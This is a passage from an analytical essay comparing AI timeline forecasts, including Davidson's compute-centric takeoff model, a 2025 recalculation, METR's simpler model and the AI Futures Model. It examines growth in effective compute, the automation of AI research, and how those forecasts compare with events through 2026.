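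Power might be a problem at around the same time. Training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours. If chips do 40 percent more computation per unit of energy each year, a run in 2030 would need about 106,000 gigawatt-hours. Over a four-month run, that would take the output of about 36 large nuclear reactors. Developers could use several sites or train for longer, but they would still need the electricity. Local opposition makes this harder. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

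The evidence on chips favours faster growth than Davidson expected. His guesses for total spending and FLOP per dollar imply that the world's supply of computing power grows about 1.6 times a year, but the computing capacity of AI chips has recently grown about 3.3 times a year. Developers therefore don't need to raise the share of chips used in the largest run nearly as fast as he assumed. For the largest run's compute to grow 4.5 times a year, that share has to rise by only a third each year, and at that rate it would take more than seven years to rise tenfold.

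If the share stopped rising while chip supply kept growing at the same rate, physical compute would still grow by 0.52 OOMs a year, compared with Davidson's 0.20. The slowdown he expected from this cause would therefore be mild. But chip supply can't keep growing that fast without enormous investment, so cost would still limit growth.

Better hardware is unlikely to make up for a slowdown in spending. Returns to hardware research have fallen. Between 1970 and 2008, each doubling of cumulative research produced about seven doublings of FLOP per dollar, but more recently it has produced between four and five. Extra research spending also takes a long time to speed up progress, because progress depends on the cumulative total. If growth in yearly spending on hardware research jumps from 5 to 17 percent, Davidson calculates that the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach even 10 percent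 growth. When AI reaches 20 percent automation early and developers cross the gap in a few years, most of the benefit comes after they have crossed it.

Slower growth in compute could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. If algorithms and compute both start at 100, capability, their product, is 10,000. Making algorithms ten times better would normally raise capability to 100,000, but in the extreme case it stays at 10,000 until compute grows. Doubling compute then raises capability to 40,000. The better algorithms give their full benefit only once compute has also risen tenfold, which takes capability to a million.

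The real relationship is probably less severe. As they point out, researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and might look for other improvements if they expected compute to stay flat.

This uncertainty matters more than exactly when spending slows. Suppose spending on the largest run grows at only 22 percent a year from about 2030 and hardware keeps improving at its recent rate. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year. If they improve by only 1.5 times a year, it grows by 0.4 OOMs a year, which is Davidson's figure. If developers began crossing the gap in 2025 at the faster rate that precedes the slowdown, they would cross a four-OOM gap before spending slowed around 2030, but the slowdown would substantially delay the end of an eight-OOM gap.

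### Whether the largest run still measures capability

All of this assumes that the size of the largest training run measures what AI can do. Grok 4 gives reason to doubt this, since it was the largest known run but not markedly better than competitors trained with less compute. Reinforcement learning makes the measure harder to use, because its compute belongs in a training run's total but developers publish little about how much they use or how much capability it adds per FLOP.

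Developers can also make up for a smaller training run by using more compute to run the finished model, which is called inference. In one case Davidson cites, OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each maths problem and picked the best, which helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. This uses more compute per answer, but the size of the training run doesn't reflect the gain.

We can avoid this problem by working backwards from capability to effective compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues use Epoch's data to estimate how the score rises with training compute, and their estimate implies about 15 points per OOM. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which corresponds to about 1.1 OOMs of effective compute. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and the comparison appeared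 in September 2026, so the two models were released at most 19 months apart. Anthropic's models therefore gained at least 0.7 OOMs a year, regardless of how the company divided its compute.

This is rough, but it fits the newer measurements better than an average of 0.5. The true gain may be larger, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and a simple comparison across models could attribute some of the algorithms' contribution to compute. But developers may have improved benchmark scores faster than performance on paid work. With this measure of effective compute, the limits on cost and power are also less precise than they appear, because they apply to training runs and only indirectly to capability.

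### How partial automation speeds up research

People have so far done the research that improves algorithms and chips, but in Davidson's model AI gradually takes over parts of it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers spread evenly over ten equally important tasks. When AI takes over two of the tasks, the 20 people who did them move to the other eight, which then have 12.5 researchers each instead of ten. If AI keeps pace on its two tasks, the laboratory does 25 percent more research. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies research by at least 1/(1−x).

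A laboratory could run enough copies of an AI to write a thousand times as much code as before, but the extra code would soon stop helping because people would still have to choose the experiments and interpret the results. How soon depends on how well more work on one task can substitute for less on another. Under Davidson's best guess for this substitutability, even unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks can't multiply research by more than 1/(1−x)³, where x is the share of tasks automated.

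| Share of research tasks automated | Minimum speed-up | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x |
| 40% | 1.67x | 4.6x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |
| 90% | 10x | 1,000x |

*Arithmetic from the two formulas.*

Davidson expects automating 20 and 40 percent of AI research to give speed-ups of 1.3 and 1.8, just above the minimum. These speed-ups come mostly from people moving to other tasks, and abundant AI labour adds little. In his full model, software research also needs computing power for experiments, which neither people nor AI can replace with more thought.

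Faster algorithmic research speeds up only part of the growth in effective compute. Of the rate of 1.08 OOMs a year, algorithms supply 0.48 and physical compute 0.60. If AI makes algorithmic research 1.3 times as fast, the total rises to 1.22 OOMs a year, an increase of 13 percent. If AI makes it 1.8 times as fast, the total rises to 1.46, an increase of 35 percent. These are immediate effects, and they shrink as researchers use up the easier ideas.

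In Davidson's simulations, most of the acceleration in algorithmic progress comes shortly before full automation. The median time for algorithms to double in efficiency is 2.9 years when full automation is ten years away, 2.4 years when it is five years away, 1.2 years when it is two years away, and 0.2 years when it is one year away. The median time from 20 percent to full automation is about three years, so when AI reaches 20 percent, algorithms are improving only moderately faster than before. Seeing no dramatic acceleration at that point therefore tells a forecaster little about whether one will follow.

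### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

By 2026, AI companies reported large productivity gains. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company said each engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People judge their own productivity poorly, and engineers can write many lines of code while doing little research.

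The same authors calculate that each ECI point would have to raise research effort by at least 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or training compute. Algorithms have recently improved about threefold a year while research inputs also grew about threefold, so 1 percent more research effort brings roughly 1 percent better algorithms in the long run. A 1 percent improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 ECI points, and for the loop to sustain itself, that gain must raise research effort by at least another 1 percent, or about 15 percent per full point.

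They then compare this threshold with Anthropic's experience. If Claude gave engineers no measurable help in early 2025 and made them four times as productive 16 ECI points later, productivity rose by 9 percent per point, well below the 15 percent threshold. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the METR survey would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point.

Even the 9 percent overstates the effect on research as a whole, because research needs computing power as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in productivity multiplies research effort by about 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

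The threshold is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research inputs still grow threefold, each increase in research effort yields about twice as much progress, and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. The 9 percent figure would then exceed the threshold, but the 3 percent figure would not. The disagreement about algorithmic progress therefore affects both how fast effective compute grows now and how close that growth is to accelerating on its own.

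The average since early 2025 may also hide a recent increase. If engineers were 1.5 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after the next eight, each of the later points would have added about 12 percent. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests the company finds the agents much more useful than before. This growth doesn't show how much research the agents do, since their share could have started very small.

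An acceleration might also be brief. If training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even cutting that process's compute to zero would only halve the total. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other process too. When METR surveyed forecasters in 2025 about whether the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, the median expert gave it a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8 percent.

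Faster AI research might not bring full automation closer at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making code run faster, from the broad abilities that most paid work requires. AI improves most easily at tasks whose results a computer can check, including much of the work of making algorithms more efficient. A laboratory could therefore raise its measured effective compute very quickly while its models made slow progress at managing people or judging a vague request. In Davidson's framework, every additional OOM brings AI closer to doing all cognitive work, but OOMs that came mainly from narrow improvements would add less progress toward that point.

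## A recalculation that moved full automation from 2040 to about 2030

In early 2025, a forecaster reran the public version of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model after changing two inputs: how fast effective compute grows, and how much AI research the AI systems of 2024 could already automate. With the original inputs, the model reaches 20 percent automation in 2036 and full automation in 2040. With the new ones, it reaches 20 percent in 2026, ten years earlier, and full automation in late 2028, about eleven years earlier.

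The 20 percent point in 2026 is a result of this calculation, not an assumption. The forecaster thought 2024 systems very likely fell short of 20 percent and started from a much lower estimate of what they could do.

### From 2.5 percent of AI research to full automation

The forecaster estimated that companies could use late-2024 systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to automate between 1 and 10 percent of the tasks in AI research, with 2.5 percent as the central value. The forecaster admitted that this was hard to ground in data, but METR's tests gave it some support. In mid-2024, METR found that the best models did about as well on software, cybersecurity and machine-learning tasks as a fairly good researcher given 30 minutes. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, the best models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers who had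 worked for roughly four hours, though people gained much more from extra time. AI researchers whom Epoch interviewed disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work, but expected it to automate software engineering first and inventing hypotheses later.

None of this evidence gives a percentage. As a rough check, the forecaster supposed that a researcher earning $500,000 a year would pay about $500 a month for AI help with core tasks, which is $6,000 a year, or 1.2 percent of salary. But people also pay for tools that speed up a task without taking it over, so the price is better evidence of usefulness than of automation.

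The forecaster next estimated the effective compute of the 2024 systems. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, multiplying about 3e25 physical FLOP by threefold yearly algorithmic progress since 2022 gave about 5e26 effective FLOP in 2022 terms. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed the size of their models, so the forecaster guessed it from their prices and arrived at about 1e27 effective FLOP for o1 and 5e26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation uses 1e27.

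Davidson's curve then converts 2.5 percent automation at 1e27 effective FLOP into a requirement for full automation. The curve has two OOMs between 1 and 20 percent and four more between 20 and 100 percent. If every doubling of the share between 1 and 20 percent takes the same number of OOMs, each of the 4.3 doublings takes 0.46. Going from 1 to 2.5 percent takes 1.3 doublings, or 0.6 OOMs, which leaves 5.4 of the original six. Multiplying 1e27 by 10^5.4 gives about 2.5e32 effective FLOP. The forecaster used 2e32, and Davidson's best guess was 1e36.

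The 1e27 figure could easily be wrong by a factor of a few, since prices depend on profit margins as well as on size. Most of this error cancels if one counts forward from the same systems, because halving the starting estimate also halves the requirement and leaves the gap between them at 5.4 OOMs.

A larger problem is that the forecaster applied a percentage of AI research to a curve for the whole economy. In Davidson's model, wake-up comes when AI can automate 6 percent of all cognitive tasks, and by then it can automate 20 percent of AI research. On the curve above, 6 and 20 percent are 0.8 OOMs apart. If AI research has the same head start at lower levels, systems that could automate 2.5 percent of research could automate only about 0.75 percent of all cognitive work, and full automation would need about 1.6e33 effective FLOP. That would delay full automation by nine months if effective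 compute grows twelvefold a year (1.08 OOMs), or by about a year and a half at 0.5 OOMs a year. The forecaster knew of the head start but expected it to be partly offset by the help AI gives to research before it can do most of it, which the year-by-year scenarios also leave out.

### Which of the two changes matters more

The forecaster ran the public model with each change separately and then with both.

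| Inputs | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth of effective compute only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

*Results from the public version of the Full Takeoff Model.*

Faster growth alone brings the date forward by about five years, and lowering the requirement alone brings it forward by eight. Together they bring it forward by only eleven, because faster growth saves less time when there are fewer OOMs to cross. The forecaster credited faster growth with about half of the total, which is on the high side, since it saves five years if applied first and only three if applied after the requirement is lowered. Lowering the requirement, which rests on a guess about AI research in 2024 and is the more doubtful change, therefore accounts for more than half of the shift.

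Effective compute grows about twelvefold a year with the new inputs, compared with 2.5-fold with the old ones. The time needed to cross a gap depends on OOMs per year, which rise from 0.40 to 1.08, so developers would cross the same gap 2.7 times as fast. The forecaster also described the new growth as five times as fast as the old, which is about right for the yearly multiplier but not for the speed of crossing a gap.

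To make the public model grow at the new rate, the forecaster adjusted both algorithmic progress and physical compute. Threefold algorithmic progress a year, at Davidson's 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research, required research inputs to grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. For physical compute, the forecaster made the share of chips devoted to training grow faster and left worldwide chip spending alone, reasoning that the AI boom had not yet expanded chip production much. The model caps that share at 10 percent, and faster growth reaches the cap sooner. This probably explains why faster growth alone gives a date as late as 2034. By the simple formula, twelvefold annual growth from 1e27 at the start of 2025 would reach 1e36 in a little over eight years, in 2033, even without help from AI. Chip supply has since grown much faster than the forecaster assumed, which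 makes this part of the update look cautious.

The original date of 2040 is four years earlier than the 2044 in Davidson's best-guess run, and the forecaster doesn't explain why. The public model's later base year raises the requirement, which should delay the date, so it can't be the reason. Most of the difference arises before AI reaches 20 percent automation, which happens in 2036 in the forecaster's version and about 2039 in Davidson's. The recalculation replaces the main inputs for those years, so the discrepancy probably has little effect on the updated date. However, the update looks larger when measured from 2044, at fifteen years.

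### The three scenarios

The public model is awkward to adjust year by year, so the forecaster worked out three scenarios in a spreadsheet. The scenarios leave out AI's contribution to research until AI becomes the main driver of algorithmic progress, about a year before full automation. From that point, the forecaster added the resulting acceleration by hand.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
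|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that 2024 systems could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Distance from 1 to 100 percent (OOMs) | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Growth of physical compute | Stays at the recent rate | Slows from 4x to 2.5x a year around 2030 | Slows from 4x to 1.5x a year in the early 2030s |
| Algorithmic progress | Stays at 3x a year | Slows from 3x to about 2.25x a year | 1.5x a year |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027–2028 | 2035–2036 |

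*The forecaster's assumptions and results.*

The headline date of about 2030 is the forecaster's mean, which is close to the simple average of the three scenarios. The scenarios aren't percentiles. Every input in the aggressive scenario makes the date earlier, and almost every input in the conservative one makes it later, so each combination should be less likely than any single assumption in it.

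In the central scenario, AI can automate about 10 percent of AI research by the end of 2025, over 20 percent by the end of 2026, and half by the end of 2027. By then it outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task that takes less than a week, but people are still better at staying coherent over projects that last years. Human researchers and investors still drive most of the progress through 2027, and the pace barely rises. Progress speeds up sharply in 2028, when AI can do more than 80 percent of the research, and full automation arrives by the end of that year.

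The crossing from 20 percent to full automation therefore takes two to three years, compared with four in the original public model. That is rather fast by Davidson's 2023 estimates. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 30 percent chance that AI goes from automating 20 percent of AI research to automating all of it in under three years, and about a 70 percent chance that it does so in under ten. Those estimates are based on a median requirement of 1e36, however, and Davidson expected faster crossings when full automation needs less compute.

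A reader who tried the public model when Davidson released it got a similar forecast, with AI automating 4 percent of AI research in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, and runaway progress in mid-2028. This only weakly supports the recalculation, because both forecasts use the same model and share its mistakes.

Without AI speeding up research, the central scenario reaches about 5e31 effective FLOP in 2029, in data centres costing around $50 billion. The forecaster considered this roughly sufficient for full automation, although it is only a quarter of the stated requirement. At twelvefold growth a year, developers would need another seven months to make up the difference. The central scenario could therefore still reach full automation around 2030 even if AI proved of little use in research.

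The conservative scenario describes something close to an AI winter. The compute used in the largest training run grows by only three orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and 2035, and because chips keep getting cheaper, hardware spending has to rise by only about 11 percent a year in the later years. Part of this projection already looks too slow. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, so developers had covered nearly half of those three orders of magnitude by mid-2025. For the rest of the scenario to hold, growth would have to slow immediately to about 1.4-fold a year.

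### What the forecaster thought could be wrong

Some of the forecaster's caveats concern the inputs. The 2024 systems might have been able to automate as little as 0.25 percent of AI research or as much as 15 percent. The distance from 1 to 100 percent might be one OOM or twelve. If it is one, AI would have almost no economic impact until shortly before it could do everything. Reinforcement learning might have raised algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, which would make the aggressive scenario more realistic. But some measured algorithmic gains come from adjustments that developers can't carry over from one family of models to the next.

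Another caveat is that the model includes a one-year delay before new chip designs enter production, but no delay while a company trains and deploys a new AI system. The largest training run in the simulation seems to benefit from each algorithmic advance immediately, whereas a real developer has to wait for the next model. With realistic delays, the steep rise in 2028 would take longer. The delays would matter less for the early part of the crossing, when AI contributes little to the pace.

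The forecaster also listed physical limits on the size of training runs, with energy limiting them at about 1e29 physical FLOP, data at 1e30, and communication within data centres at 1e31. The forecaster expected most of these limits to bind only after 2030, but the central estimate needs a run close to the energy limit. If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2022, one physical FLOP at the start of 2029 is worth about 2,200 effective FLOP, so reaching 2e32 effective FLOP takes about 9e28 physical FLOP. A modestly higher requirement or slower algorithmic progress would push the run past the energy limit, unless AI had already begun to improve algorithms much faster.

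The cost estimates also turned out too low. In the central scenario, developers train the models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion, but the forecaster later agreed that these would very likely cost more. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, but Epoch estimates that training GPT-4.5 cost only $400 million, roughly 6 percent of that, so the cost of a single training run leaves out most of a developer's spending on compute.

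The model does not include political decisions. Governments or companies might delay AI because of safety concerns or public opposition, and the forecaster considered this a major reason progress could be slower than predicted.

### If the 2024 systems had already reached 20 percent

If the systems of 2024 could automate 20 percent rather than 2.5 percent, they were three doublings further along Davidson's curve, or about 1.4 OOMs of effective compute. Effective compute grows by that much in 1.3 years at twelvefold annual growth and in 2.8 years at 0.5 OOMs a year.

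| Share automatable at 1e27 effective FLOP | OOMs to full automation | Requirement (2022 algorithms) | Full automation at 1.08 OOMs a year | Full automation at 0.5 OOMs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.0 | 1e33 | 2030.6 | 2037.0 |
| 2.5% | 5.4 | 2.5e32 | 2030.0 | 2035.8 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3e31 | 2029.1 | 2033.9 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1e31 | 2028.7 | 2033.0 |

*Arithmetic, counting from the start of 2025 with constant growth and no help from AI. The percentages follow the recalculation in using one curve for AI research and the economy.*

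If growth stays fast, an eightfold difference between estimates of what AI could do in 2024 therefore changes the date of full automation by little more than a year. The choice between the two growth rates changes it by at least four years in every row. The forecaster also remarked that the dates depend only moderately on the current share.

This robustness comes from the curve, which puts the first fifth of all tasks within two OOMs and the remaining four-fifths within the next four, so it makes little difference where in the first two OOMs today's systems are. Davidson compressed the lower levels partly to give his model flexibility, and the forecaster thought the real curve was probably smoother. Smoothing it had little effect on the dates as long as the total distance stayed at six OOMs. However, someone who thinks the first 20 percent was unusually easy disagrees about the total distance,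 and no starting share in the table captures that disagreement.

### The predictions for 2025 and 2026

The forecaster described what each scenario would look like year by year, so events can already count for or against them.

The central scenario for the end of 2025 included three- to tenfold revenue growth at the leading AI companies. Revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, the bottom of that range. The forecaster also expected Anthropic to reach AI Safety Level 3, the stage of its safety policy that requires stronger protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic applied those protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, without having established that the model needed them. The forecaster expected gains from reinforcement learning to start slowing after OpenAI's o3 model. That looks less accurate, because much of AI's recent progress has come from reinforcement learning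 and other late stages of training.

The most important prediction is that AI would be able to automate over 20 percent of AI research by the end of 2026. No one has measured this directly, but reported productivity gains give a rough range. If the gains of 1.4 to 2 times in the METR survey came entirely from people moving to tasks that AI couldn't do, AI would have taken over 29 to 50 percent of their work. If AI labour on the automated tasks was as useful as Davidson's formula permits, the same gains would require automating only 11 to 21 percent of it. The prediction is within this range, but so are figures half as large and twice as large. Some of the gain must also come from AI helping with tasks that people still do.

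The description of how people would use AI in 2026 has held up better. The forecaster expected organisations to trust AI with strong first drafts of important work, which people would then refine. This fits Epoch's tests of AI models on its own work, in which none met the standard for an employee. Public concern also rose sharply in the scenario's 2026, and local opposition has stopped some American data centres. The forecaster also predicted mass layoffs attributed directly to AI in certain industries, but this is hard to score because he or she gave no numbers and allowed that a backlash might prevent the layoffs.

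The aggressive scenario has failed. In that scenario, AI would automate more than a third of AI research in 2025, revenue would rise at least tenfold that year, and full automation would arrive by the end of 2026. In November 2026, the best model still fell short of a professional on more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

The scenario's failure doesn't refute all of its inputs. Suppose the forecaster shortened both stretches of the curve in proportion, so that 1.5 OOMs separate 1 from 20 percent and three separate 20 from 100. Systems that could automate 10 percent at the end of 2024 would then need about 3.3 more OOMs for full automation. Twelvefold annual growth supplies only 2.2 in two years, so the other OOM or so would have had to come from AI accelerating its own progress in 2026. Without that acceleration, the same inputs give full automation in early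 2028, which events haven't yet ruled out. The failure therefore counts mainly against very early acceleration, and much less against a short gap.

### Early placements after two more years

The same check applies to any estimate that places the 20 percent point in the mid-2020s. If AI could automate 20 percent of all cognitive work at the end of 2024, twelvefold annual growth would have added 2.2 OOMs of effective compute by December 2026, or 54 percent of a four-OOM gap.

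| AI reaches 20 percent | Gap crossed by the end of 2026, 1.08 OOMs a year | Share automatable by then | Gap crossed, 0.5 OOMs a year | Share automatable by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 81% | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| End of 2024 | 54% | 48% | 25% | 30% |
| End of 2025 | 27% | 31% | 13% | 24% |

*Arithmetic for a four-OOM gap, assuming that each doubling of the share above 20 percent takes the same amount of compute and that AI does not speed up its own progress.*

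By this reckoning, if AI reached the 20 percent point at the end of 2024, it could readily automate nearly half of all cognitive work two years later. If each additional OOM instead automated the same number of percentage points, the figure would be 63 percent. The Remote Labor Index suggests only 14 to 21 percent for November 2026. Even with a large allowance for error, that estimate conflicts with the combination of a 2024 placement, a four-OOM gap and twelvefold growth. A placement at the end of 2025 is harder to rule out, especially if effective compute grows more slowly.

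The recalculation's own starting point matches the Remote Labor Index much better. After correcting for AI research's head start, its central estimate implies that AI could automate about 0.75 percent of all cognitive work at the end of 2024. Adding 2.2 OOMs brings that to about 19 percent at the end of 2026. The close match is partly luck, since both figures depend on rough conversions, but it suggests that if the 20 percent point falls in the mid-2020s at all, it falls at the end of 2026 rather than in 2024.

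The evidence is less damaging to someone who meant 20 percent of AI research. Automating nearly half of AI research at the end of 2026 would be near the top of the range consistent with the METR survey. But they would have to explain why a capability that should have made research at least a quarter faster in 2024 had so little noticeable effect at the time.

It is still possible to place 20 percent automation of the whole economy in 2024 by accepting a wider gap. If the share has risen only from 20 to 30 percent in two years, while effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the gap is about 8.6 OOMs, just beyond the top of Davidson's plausible range, and full automation comes in late 2032 at the same pace. If the share has risen only to 25 percent, full automation comes in 2039 at the same proportional rate, whatever the growth rate of effective compute. The share took two years to grow by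 a quarter, and going from 20 to 100 percent takes about seven such increases.

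## Later models that start from the share automated today

The recalculation kept Davidson's curve but moved today's systems to a new place on it. METR, the AI Futures Project and Epoch AI have since built models with their own curves, each using some estimate of what AI already does. Their dates aren't directly comparable because they refer to different milestones. METR's date is for AI that can do 99 percent of AI research, the AI Futures Project's main milestone is the automation of all coding at an AI company, and Epoch's model runs until AI can do all human labour.

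### METR's model of AI research

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, describes AI research with two equations:

S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ CS)^v)

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how much it rises in a year. L is human research labour, C is physical compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can automate. As in Davidson's model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, so L is divided by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ determine how much extra labour and compute add to research, and β determines how quickly improvements get harder to find.

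The second equation converts effective compute, C times S, into the automated share of AI research. That share follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which reaches 50 percent when effective compute equals E and approaches 100 percent without reaching it.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Share of AI research that AI could automate in January 2026 | 25–50% |
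| 1/v, the slowness of automation | 1.5–4.2 |
| β, how fast improvements get harder | 0.3–1 |
| α + ζ, returns to labour and compute together | 0.8–1 |
| Labour's part of those returns | 0.12–0.35 |
| Human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Physical compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slows from 2x in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058 |

*The eight inputs of METR's model.*

Kwa calls these values educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around. He runs many simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random, and in the median simulation AI becomes able to automate 99 percent of AI research in 2032. The note gives the median as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another.

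Effective compute grows 13-fold a year at first, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, almost the same as the faster rate used in earlier sections. But physical compute grows more slowly than the usual fourfold a year, and software improves faster than the usual threefold.

### How the starting share moves METR's date

The starting share determines E. If AI could automate 37.5 percent of AI research, the middle of Kwa's range, in January 2026, then E is about 4.3 times that month's effective compute, and AI reaches 50 percent about seven months later. A higher starting share lowers E, which leaves fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute to reach 99 percent.

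| Share of AI research automatable in January 2026 | OOMs of effective compute to 99% | AI can automate 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.4 | 2036.5 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 2034.8 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 2034.2 |
| 37.5% | 6.3 | 2033.1 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 2032.1 |

*Arithmetic from METR's equations, with every other input at the middle of its range and compute doubling in 2029. The 10 and 20 percent rows lie outside METR's range.*

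With middle values throughout, the equations give early 2033, a few months after Kwa's median. Raising the starting share from the bottom of his range to the top brings the date forward by about two years. If AI could do only a tenth of AI research at the start of 2026, the date would be more than three years later than in the middle case.

The effect is this modest because automation adds little to research in the model. When the automated share of tasks rises from 37.5 to 99 percent, the number of people per remaining task rises 62-fold, but labour has an exponent of only about 0.2, so research output rises by a factor of 2.4. Over the same seven years, growth in physical compute multiplies research output by nearly 50. The date therefore depends far more on growth in compute than on how much AI already helps researchers.

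In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β and 1/v delay the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects. Solving the model's equations shows that raising β from 0.3 to 1 delays 99 percent automation from 2030 to mid-2035. Raising 1/v from 1.5 to 4.2 delays it from late 2028 to early 2038, a range more than four times as wide as that from varying the starting share. To raise AI's share of AI research from 50 to 73 percent, effective compute has to grow 4.5-fold if 1/v is 1.5 and 67-fold if it is 4.2.

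The size of the gap is still in dispute. With middle values, automating 99 percent of AI research takes 7.4 OOMs more than automating 20 percent, while Davidson put four OOMs between 20 percent and all of cognitive work. At the ends of Kwa's range for 1/v, the distance is 3.9 or 10.9 OOMs.

More than half of the 7.4 OOMs lie above 80 percent, where the curve flattens, so the date depends heavily on the endpoint. With middle values, AI can automate 90 percent of AI research in early 2029, 95 percent in 2030, 99 percent in 2033 and 99.9 percent in 2037. No evidence specifically favors 99 percent, and moving the endpoint from 95 to 99 percent has a larger effect on the date than doubling the starting share.

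The model also implies that AI reached 20 percent automation of AI research in the mid-2020s. If effective compute also grew 13-fold a year before 2026, AI reached that level around the start of 2025 in the middle case, and between mid-2024 and autumn 2025 across the range of starting shares. Even with this early date, fast growth and help from AI in research, automation takes about eight years to rise from 20 to 99 percent in the model.

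### How far to trust the present reading

Kwa converts speed-ups into shares with Amdahl's law, which gives a speed-up of 1/(1−f) when a share f is automated. Shares of 25 and 50 percent therefore correspond to speed-ups of 1.33 and 2. In Davidson's model, 1/(1−f) is only the minimum speed-up.

The same increase in code output can imply very different shares of research automated. In a later analysis, METR (2026) considers an eightfold increase in researchers' code output, which is about what Anthropic has reported. It assumes that researchers spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. If extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work (a Cobb-Douglas relationship), research output rises by the square root of eight, or 2.8-fold. By Kwa's rule, that corresponds to AI automating 65 percent of AI research. If extra code can't make up for other work at all,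 research output rises only 1.8-fold, which corresponds to 44 percent.

The middle case of Kwa's model puts automation at 48 percent in mid-2026, between these two figures. If the true share was 65 percent, AI was about ten months ahead of that path. That would bring 99 percent automation forward by a little more than a year, because the lead grows as progress along the curve slows.

Kwa is more confident than his inputs seem to justify. He thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. But his model gives 2038 when 1/v is at the top of his range and the other inputs are at their middle values. He spent about 15 hours on the model and doubts anyone can test it on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

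Some of his simplifications make the predicted date later. For example, he treats research taste (the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments) and coding as one set of tasks. His assumption that compute can always partly substitute for labour makes the date earlier.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published a more detailed model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), in December 2025. The model has 33 parameters by Kwa's count, and its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. Under the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), this milestone is reached when the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

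An automated coder may still be poor at research taste. The model therefore has a later milestone for AI that can do all AI research, and another for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Only the last is close to full automation in Davidson's sense, and the forecasters describe the model's step from research ability to general ability as very rough.

The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In the December version, the forecasters based this estimate on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. They extrapolated the trend in time horizons as effective compute grows, guessed what horizon an automated coder would have, and took the effective compute at which the trend reaches that horizon.

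The guess is very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wonders whether a horizon of one month is enough or whether it takes 100 years. Going from one month to 100 years, or 1,200 months, takes about ten doublings. If horizons double every four months, as they have recently, that would take about three and a half years.

The shape of the trend matters even more. The forecasters expect each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the one before, because AI should eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. If the doublings are steady instead, Kokotajlo's date for an automated coder moves from 2029 to 2034. Kwa found that the parameter for this assumption could move the date from 2028 to 2049, which is one reason he built a model without time horizons.

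In this version, today's coding speed-up has almost no effect on where the model places the automated coder, but it does affect how much AI helps with research on the way there. AI Futures Project compared the new model with the one behind *AI 2027*, using one forecaster's middle values. The date for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from early automation having a smaller effect in the new model.

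Part of that change came from correcting an error about diminishing returns. In the old model, a lasting twofold speed-up in research permanently doubled the growth rate of software efficiency, even though each further improvement takes more work to find. The forecasters also lowered their estimates of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

### Anchoring by coding speed-up

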